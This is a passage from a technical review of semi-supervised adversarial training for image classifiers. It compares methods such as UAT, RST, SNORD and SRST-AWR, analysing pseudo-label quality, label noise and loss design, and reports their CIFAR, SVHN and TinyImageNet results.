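Carmon and colleagues also varied the number of labels, from 2,000 to 32,000, and added the rest of CIFAR-10 to their 500,000 mined images as unlabelled data. With 8,000 labels the student matched the best fully supervised model of the time, and with 2,000 it came within about two points. The student with few labels was slightly more accurate on unaltered images than its teacher, so a teacher's accuracy does not strictly limit its student's. But the classifier that selected the mined images had been trained on all 50,000 labels. Carmon and colleagues doubt that this changes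 the outcome much, because training tolerated irrelevant images well. They also expected better results from a teacher trained with semi-supervised learning, but did not try one.

The selection of unlabelled images also affected the results of the UAT experiment. When Uesato and colleagues replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with images mined from the web, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, still 16 points above training on the 4,000 labelled images alone. A developer who has to collect unlabelled images from the web should expect the lower figure, and perhaps less, because a classifier with access to all the CIFAR-10 labels had filtered the mined images too.

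### How much the pseudo-labels matter

Uesato and colleagues also measured how many of the pseudo-labels can be wrong before robustness suffers. They trained teachers on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Each teacher then labelled 16,000 other images for a UAT-FT student. For comparison, they randomly corrupted the true labels to match these error rates.

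Robust accuracy hardly changed as pseudo-label error rose from 7% to 23% with real teachers, or from 1% to 20% with random errors. With nearly half the pseudo-labels wrong, the student still beat the supervised baseline by 6.3 points with a real teacher's errors and by 8.0 points with random ones. This small difference is consistent with the argument that systematic errors do more harm than random ones. The difference was much larger for non-robust students, whose standard accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of error in a real teacher's labels.

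Every student in the experiment also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled images, including the student whose teacher had seen only 500. The experiment therefore shows that bad pseudo-labels do little harm when combined with a fair number of good labels, but not that 500 labels are enough.

Uesato and colleagues explain the result by separating accuracy from stability. A wrongly labelled image is of little use for learning its class, but it can still teach the model to make consistent predictions on nearby images, and instability accounts for most of the robust error. If unlabelled images helped only by improving stability, pseudo-labels would be unnecessary, and UAT-OT, which ignores them, should do as well as UAT-FT. It did on SVHN, but UAT-FT was clearly better on CIFAR-10 with many unlabelled images.

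Carmon and colleagues found the same with their mined images. Their adaptation of VAT to adversarial training applied only the consistency term to the unlabelled images. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy, while RST reached 62.5% with the same network and data. They suggest that fixing the pseudo-labels in advance helps when a good teacher is available. A robust student never becomes very accurate on unaltered images, so its predictions make worse targets than those of a non-robust teacher.

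## The view that pseudo-label quality is the bottleneck

The theorems behind robust self-training assume a teacher that is already fairly accurate, but a teacher trained on a few dozen labels seldom is. Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, argue that the teacher's inaccuracy is the main obstacle to adversarial training with few labels. They say that in plain robust self-training, the teacher learns only from the labelled images and is wrong too often, and the student then treats the wrong labels as correct. Their method, SNORD (semi-supervised noise-aware online robust distillation), changes the teacher and the labels but keeps the TRADES loss.

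### The collapse of UAT++

Wu and colleagues ran UAT++, their example of plain robust self-training, on CIFAR-10 with between 10% and 0.1% of the labels. Every run used a ResNet-18, 45,000 training images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column below is AutoAttack accuracy divided by standard accuracy, the share of the student's correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Labels | Average per class | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
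|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 (10%) | 450 | 76.34% | 46.11% | 60% |
| 2,250 (5%) | 225 | 70.41% | 42.69% | 61% |
| 450 (1%) | 45 | 49.75% | 27.16% | 55% |
| 225 (0.5%) | 22.5 | 41.47% | 22.29% | 54% |
| 90 (0.2%) | 9 | 31.79% | 17.93% | 56% |
| 45 (0.1%) | 4.5 | 24.87% | 11.25% | 45% |

With 45 labels, the student classifies only a quarter of the unaltered images correctly, when guessing would get a tenth. Most of the lost robustness comes from lower standard accuracy. If 60% of the correct answers had survived the attack at every label budget, AutoAttack accuracy would still have fallen to 30% with 450 labels and 15% with 45. The student gets few images right, but its predictions remain fairly stable around those images, which fits the diagnosis that the pseudo-labels are at fault.

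The table may slightly understate how well UAT++ works. Uesato and colleagues did not release their code, so Wu and colleagues wrote their own version, which reached 45.8% under PGD-20 with 2,250 labels. Uesato and colleagues had reported 51.9% under a 20-step attack with only 2,000 labels. Different training settings may explain the gap, but even with six more points, UAT++ would still perform poorly at the smallest label budgets.

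### What wrong labels cost a robust student

CIFAR-100 is harder for the teacher. In earlier self-training methods, teachers trained with less than 10% of its labels often mislabelled more than 45% of the images. Wu and colleagues report that as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rises from 30% to about 50%, the student's standard accuracy falls by around 30% and its robust accuracy by around 20%.

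They do not specify whether these falls are relative or in percentage points, but only a relative fall fits their other results. The best fully supervised model in their comparison scores 26.87% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, so losing 20 points would leave at most 7%. Yet one of their student models scored 22.78% after training on pseudo-labels of which over 40% were wrong. A relative fall of 20% is about five points. That loss matters, but it is proportionally smaller than the loss of standard accuracy. Uesato and colleagues had also found that wrong labels hurt robustness less than they hurt standard accuracy.

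An error rate of one half makes the labels worthless in the two-class Gaussian model, but a student can still learn from such labels when there are many classes. With 100 classes, a label that is right half the time still favours the correct class heavily over any other, provided that the errors are spread over many classes.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) made label quality their central claim in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, before Wu and colleagues described themselves as the first to identify these problems. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, treated the other 46,000 images as unlabelled, and trained a small residual network for many combinations of label accuracy and number of unlabelled images. Standard and robust accuracy both rose with label accuracy. With more unlabelled images, accurate labels helped more and inaccurate ones did more harm.

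That interaction may resolve an apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues, who saw hardly any change in robust accuracy as pseudo-label error rose from 7% to 23%. Their students had 16,000 pseudo-labelled images and 4,000 correctly labelled ones, a ratio of four to one. The ratio reached 11.5 to one in the experiments of Zhang, Han and colleagues, and it is 999 to one at SNORD's smallest budget, where the student learns almost everything about the classes from its teacher.

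### Better teachers, from co-training to FixMatch

An ordinary teacher trains only on the labelled images. The ordinary teacher that Zhang, Han and colleagues trained labelled about 73% of the remaining images correctly when given 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and about 82% when given 1,000 SVHN labels. They tried three ways of including the unlabelled images in the teacher's training.

In conventional self-training, the teacher adds its most confident predictions to its own training set and continues training. This raised label accuracy, but a teacher that is confidently wrong about an image keeps training on the mistake. Co-training trains two networks on the labelled images in different orders and penalises disagreement on unlabelled ones, so that each network can correct some of the other's errors. This worked until, after about 350 epochs, their predictions were nearly identical and they could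 no longer correct each other.

Deep co-training prevents this convergence by also training each network on adversarial examples made to fool the other, so the two keep different weaknesses. Pseudo-label accuracy rose to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10, depending on the number of unlabelled images, and to between 89% and 92% on SVHN. By the Gaussian formula, reducing the error rate from 27% to 10% makes each unlabelled image three times as useful, if the errors are random.

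Students trained on the better labels had higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy under PGD, with two network designs and two adversarial losses. The evidence is weaker than the claim because Zhang, Han and colleagues give the comparison only as plots and could not test with AutoAttack, which did not yet exist.

FixMatch does better with a single network. Yang and colleagues' model reached 95.9% with the same 4,000 labels. Semi-supervised teachers are still not standard, though. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) describes the usual pseudo-labeller as one trained only on the labelled set.

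### How SNORD works

SNORD starts with a ResNet-18 teacher trained with FixMatch at the usual confidence threshold of 0.95. For each training image $x$, the teacher outputs a probability distribution $p$ over the classes, which SNORD turns into a training target for the student.

Wu and colleagues call this step noise-aware rectification. It mixes the teacher's distribution with a one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for one class and 0 for all the others:

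$$\hat y = \begin{cases}\lambda p + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\mathrm{true}} & \text{if } x \text{ has a human label}\\ \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\mathrm{PL}} & \text{if it has none}\end{cases}$$

For an unlabelled image, SNORD draws $y_{\mathrm{PL}}$ at random with the teacher's class probabilities $p$, rather than taking the most probable class, the argmax of $p$. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, the draw is "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time. SNORD sets the mixing weight λ to 0.5 for both labelled and unlabelled images, which avoids tuning a separate weight for each group.

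The third component, online robust distillation, keeps training the teacher while the student learns. The student starts after the teacher has trained for 128 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 256 on TinyImageNet-200. The teacher then updates the student's targets after every five further epochs of its own training. It also computes $p$ on a weakly altered copy of the image, so the target varies slightly each time the image is used. Wu and colleagues compare this to an ensemble. Successive versions of the teacher make mistakes on different images, so a student that learns from many versions depends less on the mistakes of any one.

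With $q(x)$ for the student's predicted probabilities and $x'$ for the attacked copy of the image, the student minimises

$$-\sum_i \hat y_i \log q_i(x) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

This is the TRADES loss with a new target in the clean term. β is the trade-off weight written as λ in the earlier account of TRADES, and Wu and colleagues set it to 6, as RST does. PGD takes ten steps of size 2/255 to find $x'$. The student trains for 200 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, and Wu and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy on validation images. Training the teacher and student takes about 32 hours in total on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, or 3.5 days on TinyImageNet-200.

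### What random draws do to the target

Suppose the teacher's distribution for an unlabelled image is $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. With λ = 0.5, the target is half of $p$, or (0.35, 0.10, 0.05), plus 0.5 on the drawn class, so there are three possible targets. The last column gives the cross-entropy for a student that predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Class drawn | Chance | Target $\hat y$ | Cross-entropy |
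|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) | 1.016 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0.35, 0.10, 0.55) | 1.566 |

Weighted by their chances, the three targets average (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which is $p$ again. The three losses average 0.829, exactly the cross-entropy that the student would have with $p$ itself as its target. This is true in general, because a class drawn from $p$ has $p$ as its average one-hot vector:

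$$\mathbb E[\hat y] = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E[y_{\mathrm{PL}}] = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)p = p$$

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so averaging the losses gives the same result as averaging the targets first:

$$\mathbb E\Big[-\sum_i \hat y_i\log q_i\Big] = -\sum_i \mathbb E[\hat y_i]\log q_i = -\sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

The consistency term does not contain $\hat y$. On unlabelled images, SNORD's expected loss is therefore the same as that of ordinary soft-label training for any λ. The weight λ only controls how far individual targets scatter around $p$. The target for class $i$ has variance $(1-\lambda)^2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero at λ = 1, where the method uses plain soft labels. Any benefit of rectification on these images has to come from the scatter.

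The argument holds only if SNORD draws a new class each time an image appears in training. Wu and colleagues define the draw for each training batch, which meets this condition. If SNORD drew one class per image and kept it, the student could memorise the draws, its predictions $q$ would come to depend on them, and the averages above would no longer apply. The argument also leaves out the labelled images, whose targets do lean towards the true class, but at the smallest budget only 45 of the 45,000 images are labelled.

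With argmax, the target in the example is always (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), which trains the student to be more certain than the teacher. Wu and colleagues present their mixing as a form of entropy minimisation, which sharpens predictions. That description fits argmax but not sampling, because with sampling the student that minimises the expected loss predicts $p$, whose entropy is 0.80 nats, compared with 0.52 for the argmax target.

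Sampling also makes each label less likely to be correct. If the teacher is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, the argmax label for images like this one is correct 70% of the time, while a sampled label is correct 54% of the time ($0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2 = 0.54$). But the argmax errors fall on the same images at every epoch. Sampling makes some of these errors vary randomly between epochs, so they partly cancel and do less harm.

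Sampling pseudo-labels from the teacher's predictions can help only where the teacher is uncertain. If the teacher labels every grey cat a dog with probability 0.98, then about 98% of the sampled labels are "dog" and the student learns the teacher's mistake. Training on hard labels, as FixMatch does, also leaves most predictions close to certain, so for many images a sampled label will seldom differ from the argmax.

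Wu and colleagues found that sampling gave better results than argmax, and that performance changed little for λ between 0.25 and 0.5. The second finding matches the calculation. The first reflects two changes at once, because switching from argmax to sampling both removes the sharpening and adds noise. They also conclude from their tests of λ that soft labels alone do worse than a mixture of soft and one-hot labels. On unlabelled images, the noise would have to cause that difference, and rectification as a whole contributes little in their ablations.

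### Label noise in adversarial training

Label noise can plausibly help a robust student. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) started with correct CIFAR-10 labels and, in each batch of adversarial training, replaced a random share of them with wrong ones, either in the attack or in the loss that trains the network.

Using wrong labels to generate the attack raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. PGD then pushed images away from the wrong class and often deeper into the right one, so the attacked images were nearly as easy to classify as unaltered ones. Wrong labels in the training loss, however, reduced robust overfitting. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training rose with the share of wrong labels up to 30%, beyond which training became unstable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a different set of labels each epoch behaves like an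 average of networks trained on each set. SNORD's random labels enter only the training loss, because the TRADES attack doesn't use labels, so they fall into the second case, where wrong labels helped.

NoiLIn redraws the wrong labels every epoch and increases their number when robust accuracy on validation images starts to fall. Adding it to a strong variant of TRADES with a large network raised standard accuracy by 2.2% without lowering AutoAttack accuracy.

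NoiLIn is only partly comparable to SNORD. By the same linearity, flipping 30% of ten-class labels uniformly is equivalent on average to label smoothing, a long-established regulariser, with a target of 0.7 for the true class and 0.033 for each of the others. NoiLIn therefore changes the average target as well as adding noise around it, and its gains could come from either. SNORD's draws add noise without changing the average target, and they favour classes to which the teacher assigns higher probability, whereas NoiLIn is as likely to change a cat's label to "lorry" as to "dog".

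A separate question is how well a student withstands wrong labels that never change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, compared ordinary and adversarial training after replacing 20% or 40% of the labels at random. By epoch 100 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network fitted the wrongly labelled images as closely as the correctly labelled ones, and its test accuracy had dropped from an earlier peak. The adversarially trained network still fitted the wrong labels much less closely than the correct ones, and its test accuracy fell little or not at all.

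Their explanation is geometric. To memorise a cat labelled "dog", a network has to create a small island of "dog" predictions in a region of cats. Adversarial training makes predictions constant in a neighbourhood of each image, so the correctly labelled cats nearby leave little room for the island. The few that do form are easy to attack. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose counting the PGD steps needed to change the prediction for an image, since the label is probably wrong if one step is enough.

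On MNIST, adversarial training did about as well with wrong labels as without them, but on CIFAR-10 some harm remained. Zhu and colleagues measured standard accuracy, so the result is only indirect evidence about robust accuracy. The explanation also depends on wrong labels being surrounded by correct ones. If a teacher mislabels nearly all the grey cats, the neighbours of a mislabelled cat are mislabelled too, and smoothing the predictions spreads the error instead of removing it.

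Even perfect labels become slightly wrong when images are adversarially perturbed. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat each image as having a true label distribution, roughly the answers that many human annotators would give. A perturbation can make a clear image more ambiguous, but adversarial training keeps the original label. If the true distribution for a class's perturbed images gives 0.9 to that class and 0.1 to the others combined, labelling them all with full certainty is equivalent to mislabelling 10% of them.

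For an idealised one-step attack, they prove that the share of wrong labels $p_e$ in a set of $N$ perturbed images satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q_D)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $q_D$ is the average true probability of the assigned class, $L$ limits how steeply the true distribution changes with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ bound its curvature. For small ε, the bound grows with the attack budget and with the ambiguity of the images, $1-q_D$. If every image is unambiguous, the leading term vanishes and the bound guarantees nothing.

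Dong and colleagues use this to explain robust overfitting, because they think the network eventually fits the hidden noise in the labels. In one test, they applied adversarial perturbations to 5,000 images and then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted prominently when the perturbations were 16/255. It did not overfit when the images were unperturbed or had random Gaussian noise of 80/255, which does not change the true labels.

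Their remedy, which resembles the one Wu and colleagues later adopted, was to mix the one-hot labels with the predictions of a previously trained robust network, in proportions chosen on validation data. On CIFAR-10 with all the labels, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.35% to 49.05% at the best checkpoint and from 41.42% to 48.80% at the last, almost eliminating robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 24.79% to 26.36%.

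SNORD's mixture differs from that of Dong and colleagues in two ways that weaken the analogy. First, they take soft predictions from a robust network on the attacked image, because that image's label is the one in doubt. SNORD takes them from a non-robust teacher on the unaltered image, and the target affects the attacked copy only through the consistency term. Second, the one-hot part of their mixture is a true label, which adds information that the soft predictions lack, whereas both parts of SNORD's mixture for an unlabelled image come from the same teacher.

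### SNORD's results by label budget

On CIFAR-10, SNORD avoids the collapse:

| Labels | SNORD, standard accuracy | SNORD, AutoAttack | Correct answers that survive | UAT++, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (0.1%) | 71.71% | 47.12% | 66% | 11.25% |
| 90 (0.2%) | 76.83% | 49.74% | 65% | 17.93% |
| 225 (0.5%) | 80.99% | 49.48% | 61% | 22.29% |
| 450 (1%) | 80.60% | 49.47% | 61% | 27.16% |
| 2,250 (5%) | 81.96% | 49.29% | 60% | 42.69% |
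| 4,500 (10%) | 82.73% | 49.14% | 59% | 46.11% |

SNORD's lead over UAT++ shrinks from 36 points with 45 labels to three with 4,500. This would be expected if SNORD's advantage comes from its teacher, because an ordinary teacher improves with more labels. However, methods that begin with robust pretraining were stronger rivals than UAT++, and had already reached 44.27% with 45 labels.

SNORD's AutoAttack accuracy stays between 49.1% and 49.8% as the number of labels rises fiftyfold, from 90 to 4,500. The downward drift is too small to interpret, because sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point. The extra labels raise the student's standard accuracy (on unaltered images) by almost six points but don't make it more robust.

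This plateau supports the case for label quality only below 90 labels, where robust accuracy still depends on the teacher. Above that, better pseudo-labels cannot raise it much, since even the best fully supervised model in the comparison, trained with the correct label for every image, reaches only 50.38%. The remaining limit must come from something all these students share, such as the number of training images, the size of the network or the adversarial loss. CIFAR-10 with a few hundred labels or more is therefore a poor test of methods that improve pseudo-labels.

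Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once, except that they repeated the 5% setting with another random seed. AutoAttack accuracy changed by 0.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on CIFAR-100. This small variation makes the plateau more credible but supports the result with 45 labels less. With four or five labelled images per class, an unrepresentative choice could make the teacher inaccurate on a whole class, and a repeat at 5% would not reveal that.

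The harder datasets show no such clear plateau:

| Dataset | Labels | UAT++, standard | UAT++, AutoAttack | SNORD, standard | SNORD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 10.43% | 3.59% | 35.44% | 19.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 17.48% | 5.66% | 44.14% | 22.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 25.12% | 10.41% | 48.09% | 23.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 38.63% | 16.01% | 52.03% | 23.94% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 10% | 31.96% | 9.26% | 41.70% | 15.26% |
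| TinyImageNet-200 | 20% | 33.36% | 9.88% | 46.84% | 16.70% |

On CIFAR-100, increasing the labels from 1% to 2% adds 3.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy, and going to 10% adds another 1.5. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak result at 1%, where each class has four or five labelled images, to the many wrong pseudo-labels that even FixMatch produces. Better pseudo-labels should still raise robustness on these datasets.

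In a later abstract, Wu and colleagues claim to improve robust accuracy over earlier methods by up to 22%. This is most likely a relative figure too. On CIFAR-100 with 2% of the labels, SNORD reaches 22.46% and the best earlier method reaches 18.48%, a lead of about four percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms.

### Labellers that need no labels for the task

The most obvious way to improve on a FixMatch teacher is to use a model that has already learned the classes elsewhere. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with text. To label an image, CLIP converts the image and a short description of each class ("a photo of a cat") into vectors, then picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP* (2023) points out that earlier pseudo-labelling needed a few labelled examples to train a first model, and that vision-language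 models remove this requirement.

The same paper reports that the usual confidence threshold is not effective when the pseudo-labels come from CLIP, so FixMatch's rule for discarding doubtful labels cannot be used unchanged. *Handling Imbalanced Pseudolabels for Vision-Language Models* (2025) summarises several replacements. GRIP first accepts only the images in each class about which CLIP is most confident, retrains on them, and accepts more each round until it has labelled the whole set. Candidate pseudolabel learning assigns an image several possible labels when a single label would be too risky. *RCPN* (2025) corrects doubtful labels by making them agree with those of similar images, and *No Labels Needed* (2025) trains a small classifier on CLIP's labels, then repeatedly refines both the classifier and the labels.

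All of this work aims at standard accuracy. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of a student trained adversarially on zero-shot labels.

A developer who tried it would have trouble judging the labels in advance. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) warns that when the quality of pseudo-labels is hard to assess, users cannot easily tell whether they will help or do harm. A few hundred human labels would be enough to estimate the overall error rate, but not to find a systematic error in one kind of image. The teacher's confidence is not a safe guide either. *C-Score* (2026) argues that it can stop tracking label quality when the unlabelled set contains irrelevant images, as sets collected from the web usually do. SNORD depends on that confidence both in FixMatch's threshold and in its random draws. Wu and colleagues tested SNORD only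 on unlabelled images from the same curated dataset as the labelled ones.

Because of the plateau, using a zero-shot teacher on CIFAR-10 would improve little beyond removing the need for the last 90 labels. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet-200 would be better tests, since FixMatch still mislabels many of their images.

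## The view that the loss and the attack need redesign

SNORD plateaus on CIFAR-10 while using the standard TRADES penalty and PGD attack, so the adversarial loss may be one limit on training with few labels. Three groups argue that these standard tools make poor use of unlabelled images. Yang and colleagues object that TRADES penalises unstable predictions equally whether they are right or wrong. Ye and colleagues object that PGD attacks every image with the same budget, regardless of its distance from the decision boundary. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, argue that the usual attack fails to disturb some of what it should.

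### Two bounds on the robust error

SRST-AWR, the method of Yang and colleagues, is short for semi-supervised robust self-training with adaptively weighted regularization. Its theory starts from the same split as TRADES, into natural error and boundary error. Let $F(x)$ be the class that the network predicts and $z(x)$ a permitted perturbation of $x$ that changes the prediction, if one exists. They prove that the robust error $\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}$ satisfies both

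$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}} \le P(Y\ne F(X)) + \mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{F(X)\ne F(z(X))\}\; p(Y\ne F(z(X))\,|\,X)\big]$$

and

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}} \le P(Y\ne F(X)) + \mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{F(X)\ne F(z(X))\}\; p(Y = F(X)\,|\,X)\big]$$

Both formulas begin with the natural error, which requires labels. The rest of each formula covers the images whose prediction an attacker can change, and weights each one by a probability. In the upper formula, here called the attacked-prediction bound, the weight is the probability that the prediction after the attack is wrong. In the lower formula, here called the clean-prediction bound, it is the probability that the prediction before the attack was right.

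An image adds to the boundary error only if the network classifies it correctly and an attack changes the prediction, in which case the new prediction must be wrong. The boundary error is therefore at most the chance that an attack changes the prediction and the new prediction is wrong. Averaging over the possible classes of each image gives the attacked-prediction bound. Averaging the definition of boundary error in the same way gives the clean-prediction bound.

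Both expectations contain $p(Y|X)$, the probability of each class given the image, rather than the image's true label. A teacher can estimate this probability for an unlabelled image. Supervised methods with a similar aim, such as MART, weight each image by its own label and so cannot use unlabelled images. SRST-AWR still depends on labels indirectly, because the teacher needs them to learn $p(Y|X)$.

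TRADES has a bound of the same form, with the probability replaced by 1. Suppose that an image is a cat with probability 0.7, a dog with probability 0.2 and a fox with probability 0.1, and that the network predicts "cat" before the attack and "dog" after it. The natural error is 0.3. The robust error is 1, because the attacker can make the network wrong whatever the true class is. The clean-prediction bound gives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, the attacked-prediction bound gives 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and the TRADES bound gives 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. The attacked-prediction bound is too high because it counts the fox's probability of 0.1 twice, once as natural error and once as boundary error.

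The clean-prediction bound is always exact, as it was in this example, because every step in its proof is an equality. Yang and colleagues nevertheless state it as an upper bound.

### The weight, computed for three images

Training needs smooth quantities in place of these probabilities. Yang and colleagues replace $z(x)$ with a PGD example $x'$ and the indicator with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from TRADES. They then estimate the two probabilities from how well the student $p$ agrees with the teacher $p_T$. Define the agreement on the unaltered image and on the attacked image as

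$$a = \sum_c p_T(c|x)\,p(c|x), \qquad a' = \sum_c p_T(c|x)\,p(c|x')$$

The weight on an image's consistency term is a mixture of the two estimates:

$$w(x) = \beta\, a + (1-\beta)(1-a')$$

With their setting of β = 0.5, this simplifies to

$$w(x) = \tfrac12\,(1 + a - a')$$

so the weight depends only on how much agreement with the teacher the attack destroys. It is 0.5 if the attack changes nothing, approaches 1 if the attack turns full agreement into full disagreement, and falls below 0.5 if the attack brings the student closer to the teacher.

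The three images below have the same teacher distribution, (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), and different student predictions.

| Image | Student, unaltered | Student, attacked | $a$ | $a'$ | Divergence | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.858 | 0.812 | 0.011 | 0.52 |
| Vulnerable | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.767 | 0.219 | 0.843 | 0.77 |
| Misclassified | (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.175 | 0.674 | 0.843 | 0.25 |

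The weight adds fairly little to the contrast between the easy and the vulnerable image. The divergence is already 76 times as large for the vulnerable one, and the weight raises that ratio to about 112. The weight has a more distinctive effect on the misclassified image. TRADES gives the vulnerable and the misclassified image the same penalty because their divergences are equal, so it trains the student to keep a wrong answer as strongly as a right one. SRST-AWR penalises the misclassified image a third as much, so the student can correct itself more easily.

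This only helps if the teacher is right. If the teacher in the example had wrongly predicted the second class, with probabilities (0.04, 0.95, 0.01), the vulnerable image would get a weight of 0.25. Training would then do little to make the student's correct prediction robust.

The theory motivates the weight β but does not explain why robust accuracy peaked at β = 0.5 when Yang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10. The clean-prediction bound is exact, so the tightest combination of the two bounds is β = 1, which gives the attacked-prediction bound no weight. But once the divergence replaces the indicator and a teacher's guess replaces $p(Y|X)$, the formula no longer bounds the robust error, so its tightness is weak evidence of how well the student will do.

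### The full loss and the distillation term

The complete SRST-AWR loss has three parts:

$$\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_i \ell_{\mathrm{LS}}(f(x_i),y_i) + \frac{\gamma}{n_u}\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T^\tau(\cdot|x_j)\,\|\,p^\tau(\cdot|x_j)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n_u}\sum_j w(x_j)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x_j)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x_j')\big)$$

Here $n_l$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images. The labelled images enter the loss only through cross-entropy with label smoothing, which on CIFAR-10 sets a target of 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the other nine. Smoothing keeps the student from becoming overconfident and so distorting the agreement scores in the weight.

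The middle sum is the knowledge distillation term, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's whole distribution over the classes. The temperature τ softens both distributions by dividing their logits before the softmax. At τ = 1.2, the value for CIFAR-10, a teacher output of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) becomes about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The other datasets use τ = 1, which leaves the distributions unchanged. Yang and colleagues set γ to 4 throughout.

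Replacing the soft labels with hard ones from the same teacher lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.72% to 50.02% but left standard accuracy almost unchanged. The soft labels seem to help because the student trains adversarially. In semi-supervised training without attacks, distillation produced a student half a point less accurate than its FixMatch teacher.

The batches also favour the labelled images. Each holds 64 labelled and 128 unlabelled images, so with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 the student trains on each labelled image nearly six times as often as on each unlabelled one. The student trains for 200 epochs, and Yang and colleagues average its weights from epoch 50 onwards (stochastic weight averaging).

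### Main results of SRST-AWR

Yang and colleagues compared SRST-AWR with the 2019 methods RST and UAT++ on four datasets. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, and the standard accuracy of the teachers. RST and UAT++ used the ordinary teachers, while SRST-AWR used the FixMatch teachers.

| Dataset | Labels | RST | UAT++ | SRST-AWR | Ordinary teacher | FixMatch teacher |
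|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 46.69% | 46.53% | 51.72% | 81.82% | 95.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 14.65% | 19.69% | 25.58% | 45.96% | 64.82% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 42.38% | 46.81% | 50.84% | 83.50% | 97.11% |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 34.00% | 40.08% | 69.99% | 56.60% | 92.46% |

SRST-AWR also had the highest standard accuracy on every dataset, including 84.56% on CIFAR-10 and 54.25% on CIFAR-100. In robust accuracy, it beat the better of the two older methods by four to six points on three datasets and by 30 points on STL-10.

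SRST-AWR also had a much better teacher, so these leads can't be attributed to the new loss alone. The teachers' accuracies differ by 14 to 19 points on the first three datasets and by 36 points on STL-10, the only dataset where SRST-AWR's lead is very large. On CIFAR-10, giving RST a FixMatch teacher closed about half of the gap between RST and SRST-AWR.

Yang and colleagues are inconsistent about how they chose their checkpoints. They say in one place that the final model is the one with the highest ten-step PGD accuracy on the test set, and in another that accuracy was measured on a validation set. Choosing on the test set would make the absolute figures slightly too high, but it should affect comparisons between methods less if all of them had the same advantage.

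### Tests of the weight with fewer labels

To isolate the effect of the weight $w$, Yang and colleagues set it to 1 for every image and kept the FixMatch teacher and the distillation term. They call this version SRST-TRADES. Most of the comparisons with it use fewer labels than the main experiments.

| Dataset | Labels | AutoAttack, $w=1$ | AutoAttack, with the weight | Standard, $w=1$ | Standard, with the weight |
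|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 43.93% | 50.76% | 79.09% | 82.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 14.43% | 16.77% | 29.74% | 33.65% |
| SVHN | 100 | 45.08% | 48.69% | 72.85% | 80.09% |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 63.41% | 72.51% | 88.19% | 90.61% |

The weight improves both measures in every case, and it raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost seven points. With the weight, cutting the CIFAR-10 labels from 4,000 to 500 lowers accuracy by only one point.

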